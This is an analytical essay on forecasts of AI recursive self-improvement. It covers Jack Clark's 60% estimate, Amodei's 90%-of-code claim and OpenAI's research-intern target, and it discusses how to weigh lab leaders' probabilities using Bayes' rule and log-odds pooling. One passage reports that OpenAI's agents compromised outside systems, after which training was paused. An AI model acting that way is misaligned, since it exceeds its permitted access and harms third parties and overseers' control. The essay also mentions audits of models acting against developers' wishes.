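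Benchmark results haven't resolved the disagreement either. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later did about equally well at predicting AI progress in 2025. Forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive, as Lifland and Ege Erdil have, because they disagree about how much one can infer from those scores about the rest of the economy.

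## What have lab leaders predicted, and how have their predictions turned out?

Few lab leaders attach both a date and a probability to a forecast. Jack Clark of Anthropic did so in May 2026, when he gave a 60% or better chance that by the end of 2028 AI could build its own successor with no people involved. He put the chance for 2027 at 30% and did not expect it in 2026. If the 30% means "by the end of 2027", a 60% total leaves 30 points for 2028. The chance for 2028, if 2027 passed without such a system, would then be 30/70, or about 43%.

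Clark first describes the event as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", but near the end of his essay he describes it as automated research in which "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". The second version is easier to check, but a model could meet it by rerunning its own training recipe on more chips, without any new ideas. Clark also expects an early demonstration with a smaller model within a year or two, since frontier models cost far more and take the work of a great many people.

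He starts with the separate tasks involved in building AI. Besides the coding tests and time horizons described earlier, he cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research using the original code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine learning contests, the best score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in 16 months. AI systems also write some of the low-level code that runs calculations on chips and can manage teams of other AI systems.

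Like Anthropic, Clark argues that most AI progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, so even uncreative AI could keep improving itself, though more slowly. He chose 2028 over 2027 because he thinks some unconventional insight is still necessary, and AI had shown little of it by May. In one of his examples, mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and found one interesting. The many mathematical results since then weaken this reason for choosing 2028, although Clark had already warned that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI.

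He also says that if nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

### Objections to Clark's essay

One critic, Arun Rao, replied that automating parts of AI research is different from running the whole process that produces a frontier model. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, akiranin reports that Rao pointed to ProgramBench, which tests whether models can recreate entire complex programs, such as the database SQLite. No model had fully completed a single task. akiranin answers that Claude Opus 4.7 got nearly all parts of most tasks right, and that models have passed one supposedly impossible benchmark after another since 2022. That is a good reason not to rely on ProgramBench for long, but Rao's distinction still holds, because a model that gets nearly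 every part of a training run right may still produce a useless successor.

akiranin adds a distinction that Clark's benchmarks tend to blur. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program lets an agent tinker overnight with the code that trains a small model. akiranin tried it on software that detects a heartbeat through a phone camera, and by morning it had beaten months of work by hand. But in such cases a very large model improves a very small one. To improve itself, the large model would have to work on something its own size, where every experiment costs far more.

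Seb Krier of Google DeepMind accepts that a self-improving loop may start but expects energy, the speed of robot manufacturing and slow human institutions to hold it back. This is a better argument against a sudden transformation of the economy than against a software singularity, which could happen inside one company on chips it already has.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected that the question is whether AI research has increasing returns, not whether AI can write AI. Clark's benchmarks measure what AI can do, but the acceleration claim also requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, which is what an r above 1 would mean. The benchmarks don't measure that. Clark's forecast could therefore come true in 2028 and progress could still slow afterwards, if the successor's successor proved much harder to build.

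### Deadlines at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026. He meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that by 2025 Anthropic expected it by early 2027. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI would do "most, maybe all" of software engineering in six to twelve months. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had not expressly said how close it was to fully autonomous self-improvement, so Clark's 60% seems to be his own estimate rather than the company's.

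OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two targets in a livestream in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as saying it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI now describes the second system as one that would work under human supervision, so the company could meet its 2028 target without Clark's forecast coming true.

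In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki cites internal results to support his "strong expectation that this speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". He gives no date or probability, but he thinks the systems of the next few years will probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as the recent ones, and will increasingly drive their own development.

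His expectation is not a forecast of a software singularity, because he also expects AI to improve the hardware it runs on. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling up, and writes that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go along with access to computing power. His view of past progress is a reason for more doubt about what a lab could do with a fixed stock of chips.

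Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has given later dates for a different event, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists his 2025 forecast that AGI would arrive in five to ten years. In 2026, akiranin reported that Hassabis still thought 2030 was possible, with people doing the research, but saw major gaps, such as memory and the ability to keep learning.

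| Who and when | Event | Deadline | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | "I think" |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | "may" |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Powerful AI | Early 2027 | Expected |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AGI | 2030 to 2035 | Estimate |
| Altman, October 2025 | Intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | "plausible" |
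| Altman, October 2025 | "Legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | "plausible" |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most or all of software engineering | July 2026 to January 2027 | Estimate |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI can build its own successor | End of 2027; end of 2028 | 30%; 60% or more |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Progress continues into recursive self-improvement | None | "strong expectation" |

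It is fair to ask whether the predicted events happened on time, even though a statement that something "may" happen or is "plausible" can't, strictly, turn out false. People repeat such statements as predictions, and the companies that made them have later claimed success.

### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made his best-known forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He thought that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and "may" be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to decide each program's purpose and overall design. The same week, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the share would be more like 20–30%, according to Fortune (2025).

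In September 2025, as the six months ran out, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He complained, reasonably, that people thought his forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers, which he had never predicted. A few weeks later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did "on many teams" but not uniformly. Many articles reported his first answer without this qualification.

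Ryan Greenblatt looked into the claim for Redwood Research, partly by talking to Anthropic employees. He concluded that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. The share of all useful code, including single-use scripts, was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. These were rough estimates from outside the company, but they fit Amodei's second answer to Benioff much better than his first.

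The answer still depends on whose code one counts.

| Code counted | Autumn 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged at Anthropic | About 50% (Redwood Research's estimate) | More than 80% in May (Anthropic) |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Closer to 90% than 50% (Redwood Research's estimate) | 90% or more (Anthropic's leaders) |
| All new code everywhere | No good measurement | Perhaps 90% or more in March (Daring Fireball's guess) |

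By the first count, Amodei predicted the direction correctly but not the date. If "more than 80%" means less than 90%, his forecast had still not come true in May 2026, eight months after the later end of his range. His prediction of "essentially all" had not come true for the company's merged code either, though it had for some individuals. One employee quoted by Anthropic had written no code for about five months. By the second count, he may have been right almost on time.

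The widest count, which covers all new code, is closest to what he said because he didn't limit his forecast to Anthropic, but it is also the hardest to measure. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was planned to mock the forecast on its first anniversary, but it concluded that AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines. Much of this, however, was code for apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written. If people still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of theirs.

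Greenblatt also tried to score the forecast. He took "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half, which would imply a chance of roughly 65% within six months. In autumn 2025 he expected the event to take nine to 15 months in all. He reckoned that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning that his own view made the actual outcome slightly more than twice as likely. However, he calculated this score afterwards and hadn't published a full forecast in advance. A twofold difference counts against Amodei, but not heavily. Krishna's 20–30% now looks much further off, at least for the companies that build AI.

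### Did OpenAI get its research intern?

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had met the first of its targets "according to our measurements". Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, reports that Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference later that month. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI judged itself by its own definition and measurements. The definition is also lenient, since the tasks can be well defined, take no more than a few days and be directed by a person.

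METR's November results, which don't depend on OpenAI's own grading, put GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon at about a working week, so tasks of a few days are within the model's range, at least when they are precisely specified. OpenAI's agents still often needed human help on tasks of four to eight hours, as described earlier, but a human intern would need help too.

A comparison with actual interns would be more convincing. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He is one employee speaking about his own company's model, but his comparison fits what most people would take "intern-level" to mean. OpenAI could test this by giving its summer interns and its agents the same assignments and having researchers judge the results without knowing who or what produced them.

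On a fair reading, OpenAI met the target on time. It has not shown that its agents can do everything a good intern does, such as learning how a team works over a summer and then proposing their own project. This gap matters more for the 2028 target, because an "automated AI researcher" could mean anything from a more reliable intern to a system that chooses its own questions. OpenAI's next announcement would be much easier to judge if the company published its test for that target well before March 2028.

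Deliberate slowdowns could also make the 2028 forecasts hard to score. If a lab pauses and then misses its date, it may have been too optimistic about the technology, or it may have been on schedule until the pause. After its agents compromised outside systems in the summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. So far the restrictions have affected OpenAI's work less than they might seem to. When new security rules in August cut the chips assigned to training Astra-class models by 59% in a week, other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

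### Who was too optimistic?

Two assessments published in 2026 seem to differ on how accurate company leaders' forecasts have been. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that events the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

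| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
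| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The researchers in the last row answered in December 2024, and their question gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example. AI solved one of these in September 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance to such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

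Even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Anthropic's own cautious extrapolation from METR's time horizons did well. The company wrote in 2026 that AI could become capable of tasks lasting days that year, and by November METR was reporting a time horizon of about a working week.

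Todd's sample is small, and the forecasts in it are not independent. Many of the misses would follow from a single surprise, that AI stayed on the faster trend it had been on since 2024. Todd made his own formal forecasts in a hurry, and only two missed his stated ranges, both by being too slow. Anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look accurate after eighteen months of unexpectedly fast progress. Not every forecast was too slow, however. Todd's median for the revenue of frontier companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which looks too high, and most forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

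Forecasts over a single year were also closer. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, respondents expected 60% and the best model scored 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The very large errors in Todd's table come mostly from 2026, when mathematics progressed faster than nearly everyone expected.

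AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions, gives the leaders a much worse record. By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 forecasts and marked four as missed. Three of those came from company heads: Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, whose numbers in the United States then kept growing. The only hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

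The Ledger has five verdicts, even fewer than Todd had, and choosing predictions that attract attention favours rash ones. But the two scorings differ mostly in what they count. In the Ledger, an event that happens a few months after its deadline is a miss, whereas Todd measures the delay and treats the same event as nearly a success. Someone deciding whether to prepare for an event will usually care more about how late it is than whether it meets the deadline.

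Neither scoring shows how to adjust a forecast for 2028. If the events leaders predict arrive up to a year late however far off the deadline is, Clark's date of the end of 2028 becomes the end of 2029 at the latest. If delays grow in proportion to the time forecast, so that six months can become 18, the 32 months in Clark's forecast can become 96, which would put the event in 2034. Almost all of the leaders' forecasts that have come due looked a year ahead or less, so we can't tell from them which pattern holds.

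## How much weight should a lab leader's probability get?

A lab leader may know more about the future of AI research than anyone outside the company, but may also profit from being believed. Jack Clark's 60% forecast for the end of 2028 is a good one to test because it gives a specific probability. When Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, Redwood Research couldn't tell how likely the company thought it was. "We expect" suggested more than 50%, while "could" and "pretty well on track" suggested perhaps a little over 25%.

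### What does the 60% describe?

A forecast about automated research can be about what AI can do, what companies use it for, or how fast progress becomes. Clark's forecast is about ability, since he writes of a system that "could" build its successor. Ryan Greenblatt also forecast ability in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he gave the probability of the capability existing, "not necessarily being used". Use could come later, because a company may hold back a capable system for safety reasons or need the chips for something else.

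Acceleration needs a separate estimate. If a reader accepts the 60% and thinks there is an even chance that a fully automated lab would keep accelerating without more chips, then the chance that AI gains the ability by the end of 2028 and goes on to set off a software singularity is half of 60%, or 30%.

It also helps to decide in advance what would count as a miss. Under Clark's looser wording, a model that reran its own training recipe might fulfill the forecast. A stricter test would require the new model to be clearly better than its predecessor, with no person changing the code, data or plan. Someone who gives the looser version 60% could easily give the stricter one 40%.

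### Do the figures for different years fit together?

Clark's figures imply a 43% chance for 2028 if nothing has happened before then. This is only approximate, because he wrote "60%+" and gave his 30% for 2027 only as what he would say if pushed. If he meant 70% by the end of 2028, the chance for that year would be 40/70, or 57%.

If 2027 ends without such a system and there is no other relevant news, Clark should lower his forecast for the end of 2028 from 60% to 43%. If he keeps it at 60%, he should be able to name the new evidence that justifies doing so.

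If the chance stayed at 43% a year, the total would reach 77% by the end of 2029 and 87% by the end of 2030. But Clark says a miss in 2028 would reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach to AI, so he presumably expects a much lower chance after that. Most of his remaining 40% must therefore cover the possibility that the current approach needs new human ideas. This is consistent, and it makes the forecast easier to argue with, because a critic can dispute the speed if they think the current approach will work by 2032, or the size of that 40% if they think it will never work.

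### What do insiders know?

People at AI companies can try models before the public does and see how much computing power each improvement took. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders give this inside information too little weight. Many people shortened their timelines in November after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed. He points out that people with access to the private data had been saying for some time that it implied short timelines, and asks why anyone was surprised when METR looked at the data and reacted the same way.

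He is right about that case, in which outsiders such as Greenblatt had expected much less acceleration. METR's finding supports what insiders said about the present, which they can measure, but it is a much weaker test of their forecasts for 2028. Employees whose private information is unremarkable also have little reason to announce it, so the insiders who speak up are not a random sample of those who have seen the data. Even having the data doesn't settle the matter, since METR found that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

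Lab leaders' forecasts differ in how much they rely on private information. Clark says he relied primarily on public information, meaning scientific papers and products that companies have released. His work at Anthropic probably still influenced which public evidence he found convincing. But readers can check most of his case, and they have little reason to give his forecast more weight for private information he doesn't claim to have used. Outsiders can have unpublished evidence too. According to Redwood Research, Greenblatt's forecast of just under 30% drew on his own experiments and on results from METR and Epoch AI that were not yet public.

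The kind of private information a lab leader has also matters. Early access to the next model helps a lot in forecasting the next few months, but Clark's deadline was 32 months away when he wrote. For a forecast that long, it would be more useful to know how much each new model has raised the output of Anthropic's researchers, and whether that gain is growing.

Knowing a subject well also doesn't guarantee forecasting it well. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on two decades of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, they did worse than simple statistical rules, and the more famous experts tended to be more overconfident. Unlike Tetlock's experts, lab leaders partly control what they are predicting. A leader can put more staff and chips into automating research, so the forecast is partly a plan. That makes it more informative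 than a pundit's guess, though plans often run late.

### Incentives in both directions

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. Its shares sold for $83 each and opened at $111.50. At the day's peak, the company was worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors will pay more for a company if they believe its AI will soon do most research by itself. Salvaggio discusses the claims about self-improvement alongside the share sale, and calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom.

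Similarly, the programmer Simon Willison says in *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark* that he tends to ignore such statements, especially from labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy. But he takes Clark more seriously than many other sources because of Clark's long-running newsletter on AI research. This exception is sensible because the newsletter lets readers see how Clark treats evidence from other companies. Clark's essay also includes evidence against his own forecast. He notes that ten years have passed since Move 37, a famously original move by DeepMind's Go program, without a more impressive flash of machine insight, and counts this as weak evidence that AI still lacks creativity.

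Other incentives favour caution. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that on September 12, while Anthropic was preparing its share sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". A company that cared only about its share price would have little reason to say this. Frightening forecasts also invite regulation, which could cost Anthropic money.

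A cynic could say the warning is advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful enough to need special laws. Large companies can also afford to comply with rules that would put a start-up out of business. So the call to slow down is only moderate evidence of sincerity. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic gave up something valuable that its competitors kept.

The same company can also have a reason to play down its progress. Anthropic ruled out a doubled pace more firmly in the public version of its August risk report than in the private version quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. A doubled pace would have meant reaching a threshold in the company's safety policy. Readers can compare what a company tells investors, regulators and evaluators about the same quantity. If it gives them all the same answer even when it would gain from telling one audience a high number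 and another a low one, incentives probably don't explain the answer.

### Who chooses to work at a lab?

Even if everyone at a lab were sincere, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks. People who expect AI to transform the world soon have an unusually strong reason to work on it, while those who dismiss the idea can take other jobs.

Suppose that 20% of qualified researchers expect full automation soon, and that they are five times as likely as the others to join a lab. The ratio of believers to others on the lab's staff would then be 20 × 5 to 80, or 100 to 80. Believers would make up 56% of the staff, even if nobody had learned anything about when automation will arrive by working there.

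These numbers are invented, and selection can also work the other way, as when people leave because they think the work has become too dangerous. Selection affects outsiders too, since someone who makes a living as an AI critic was probably unimpressed by AI to begin with. Selection is a reason to give little weight to how many people hold a view, but it doesn't weaken their arguments, and it matters less for people who changed their minds. Clark says he came to his view "reluctantly", which would be better evidence if he had published his probabilities for earlier years. A lab could measure the effect of selection by asking new employees for their forecasts on their first day and again a year later.

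### What does an outside audit add?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. The update says evaluators shouldn't own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally.

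METR mostly meets this standard. It is funded by donations, according to Chan and Huamani, but its free access to the companies' models also supports its own research and engineering. Salvaggio describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. Free access gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, though a far weaker one than owning shares would.

The terms of an audit matter too. In October 2026, METR staff reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk report, on whether its models might act against their developers' wishes when the stakes are high. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But even an unused veto weakens a favourable review, because readers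 can't know whether an unfavourable one would have appeared.

METR had better terms for its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, because it could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what Anthropic had redacted. Readers therefore know that the evidence has a large gap and roughly where it is.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists always have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying. If they can see the evidence, they don't also have to trust its judgement on difficult questions, and they can tell which evaluators are competent. She adds that scientists outside the companies have much less to gain from going faster than company employees do.

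When a company redacts the best evidence, an audit is best treated as the opinion of another expert who has seen the private data and owns no shares in the company. That opinion can still be valuable. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR wrote that it accepted the conclusion on other grounds, but would probably have rejected it based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Without the review, readers would have had to guess whether the conclusion was false or just poorly supported.

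No audit has tested Clark's 60% estimate. METR measured Anthropic's recent pace, which is only indirect evidence about the forecast. But evaluators could make future forecasts easier to judge. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the data METR saw included Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results. An evaluator could keep such forecasts confidential and later publish how accurate they were, which would reveal little about how the company builds its models. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful approach, a congressional subpoena that would make Anthropic hand over the full report and what else it knows.

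### How far should one statement move you?

All of these considerations come down to two questions. How likely would the leader be to make this statement if the event were near, and how likely if it were not? Bayes' rule turns the answers into a revised probability:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the event is near ÷ chance of the statement if it is not)

Suppose a reader starts with a 25% probability that the event will happen by the end of 2028, which is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. The reader thinks a leader would make such a forecast with 80% probability if the event were going to happen by then, and with 50% probability if it were not, because of incentives, selection and honest mistakes. The ratio of 80% to 50% is 1.6. Multiplying the starting odds by 1.6 gives new odds of 0.53, or a probability of about 35%.

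| The reader's view of the leader | Chance of the statement if the event is near | Chance if it is not | A prior of 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would say it anyway, as marketing | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| Informed but biased | 80% | 50% | 35% |
| Informed and mostly candid | 80% | 20% | 57% |

People who call such forecasts marketing and people who think outsiders ignore insiders disagree mainly about the third column. A salesman's forecast can be true and still be no evidence if he would have made it either way. To move from 25% to Clark's 60%, a reader would have to think Clark was 4.5 times as likely to make his forecast if the predicted event will happen as if it won't, for example 90% likely versus 20%.

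A second leader who makes a similar forecast adds less evidence than the first, because leaders of competing labs read the same papers, face similar incentives and listen to one another. If the two statements were independent, another ratio of 1.6 would raise the probability from 35% to 46%. But once one leader has made a bold forecast, another might do so with 95% probability if the event were near and 90% if it were not. In that case, the second statement raises the probability only to 36%.

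A reader's starting probability should not already reflect the leader's prediction. If a reader's 25% came from articles about lab leaders' predictions, adjusting it for those predictions again would count them twice.

### Pooling an insider with an outsider

A standard way for readers with no prior to combine two forecasts is to average their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability. Clark's 60% has log-odds of 0.41, and an outsider's 30%, close to Greenblatt's figure, has −0.85. The average, −0.22, converts back to about 45%. If the outsider counts three times as much, perhaps because of better incentives or a better record, the result is 37%.

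The choice of outsider matters more than the weights. A direct reply to Clark, *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, puts the chance below 10%, though its author thinks the event is possible by 2036. Replacing the outsider's 30% with 10% lowers the equally weighted estimate to 29%. Readers should therefore choose forecasters before looking at their numbers.

For 60% and 30%, an ordinary average also gives 45%. The methods differ when someone is very confident. If the outsider says 1% instead of 30%, the ordinary average is about 30%, while averaging log-odds gives 11%. Averaging log-odds is right if the outsider has good reasons for saying 1%, but it gives a lot of influence to anyone who is careless with small probabilities.

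Research on aggregation supports working with log-odds, though most of it covers larger groups and shorter deadlines. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested a log-odds method on more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several common alternatives. Their method also moves the average further from 50%. One reason to do this, according to Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014), is that each forecaster usually has only part of the available information, so the group as a whole should be more confident than its typical member.

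That reasoning fails when everyone has the same information. Suppose two people each start at 25% and arrive at 60%, a move that multiplies the odds by 4.5. If they read the same papers, the second forecast adds almost nothing and the answer stays at 60%. If each found independent evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 4.5 twice, which gives 87%. Averaging gives 60% in both cases, which is far too low in the second.

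Clark and Greenblatt are much closer to the first case, because both rely heavily on the same models, benchmarks and time horizons. They disagree mostly about what this evidence means, for example whether AI needs better research judgement before it can replace researchers. The 45% is a compromise between two interpretations, and shouldn't be made more extreme as if it combined two bodies of evidence. A reader who can tell which interpretation is better should use it instead. Likewise, if one forecaster has seen everything the other has and more, averaging loses information, unless the better-informed one is also more biased.

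Pooling also misleads when the forecasts are for different events. An AI could build its own successor long before it met Greenblatt's strict standard for full automation, so he might well give Clark's event more than 30%, which would raise the pooled figure. The critic who says less than 10% is discussing recursive self-improvement with no people involved at any stage, which may be harder than building one successor.

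Finally, both forecasts date from the first half of 2026, before METR's assessment and most of the year's mathematical results. The best remedy is to ask each forecaster for a new number. Failing that, a reader can update the pooled figure, because averaging log-odds gives the same answer whether the new evidence is applied before or after pooling. If a reader judged the later evidence 1.6 times as likely if the event is near as if it is not, Clark's 60% would become 71%, the outsider's 30% would become 41%, and the pooled 45% would become 56%.
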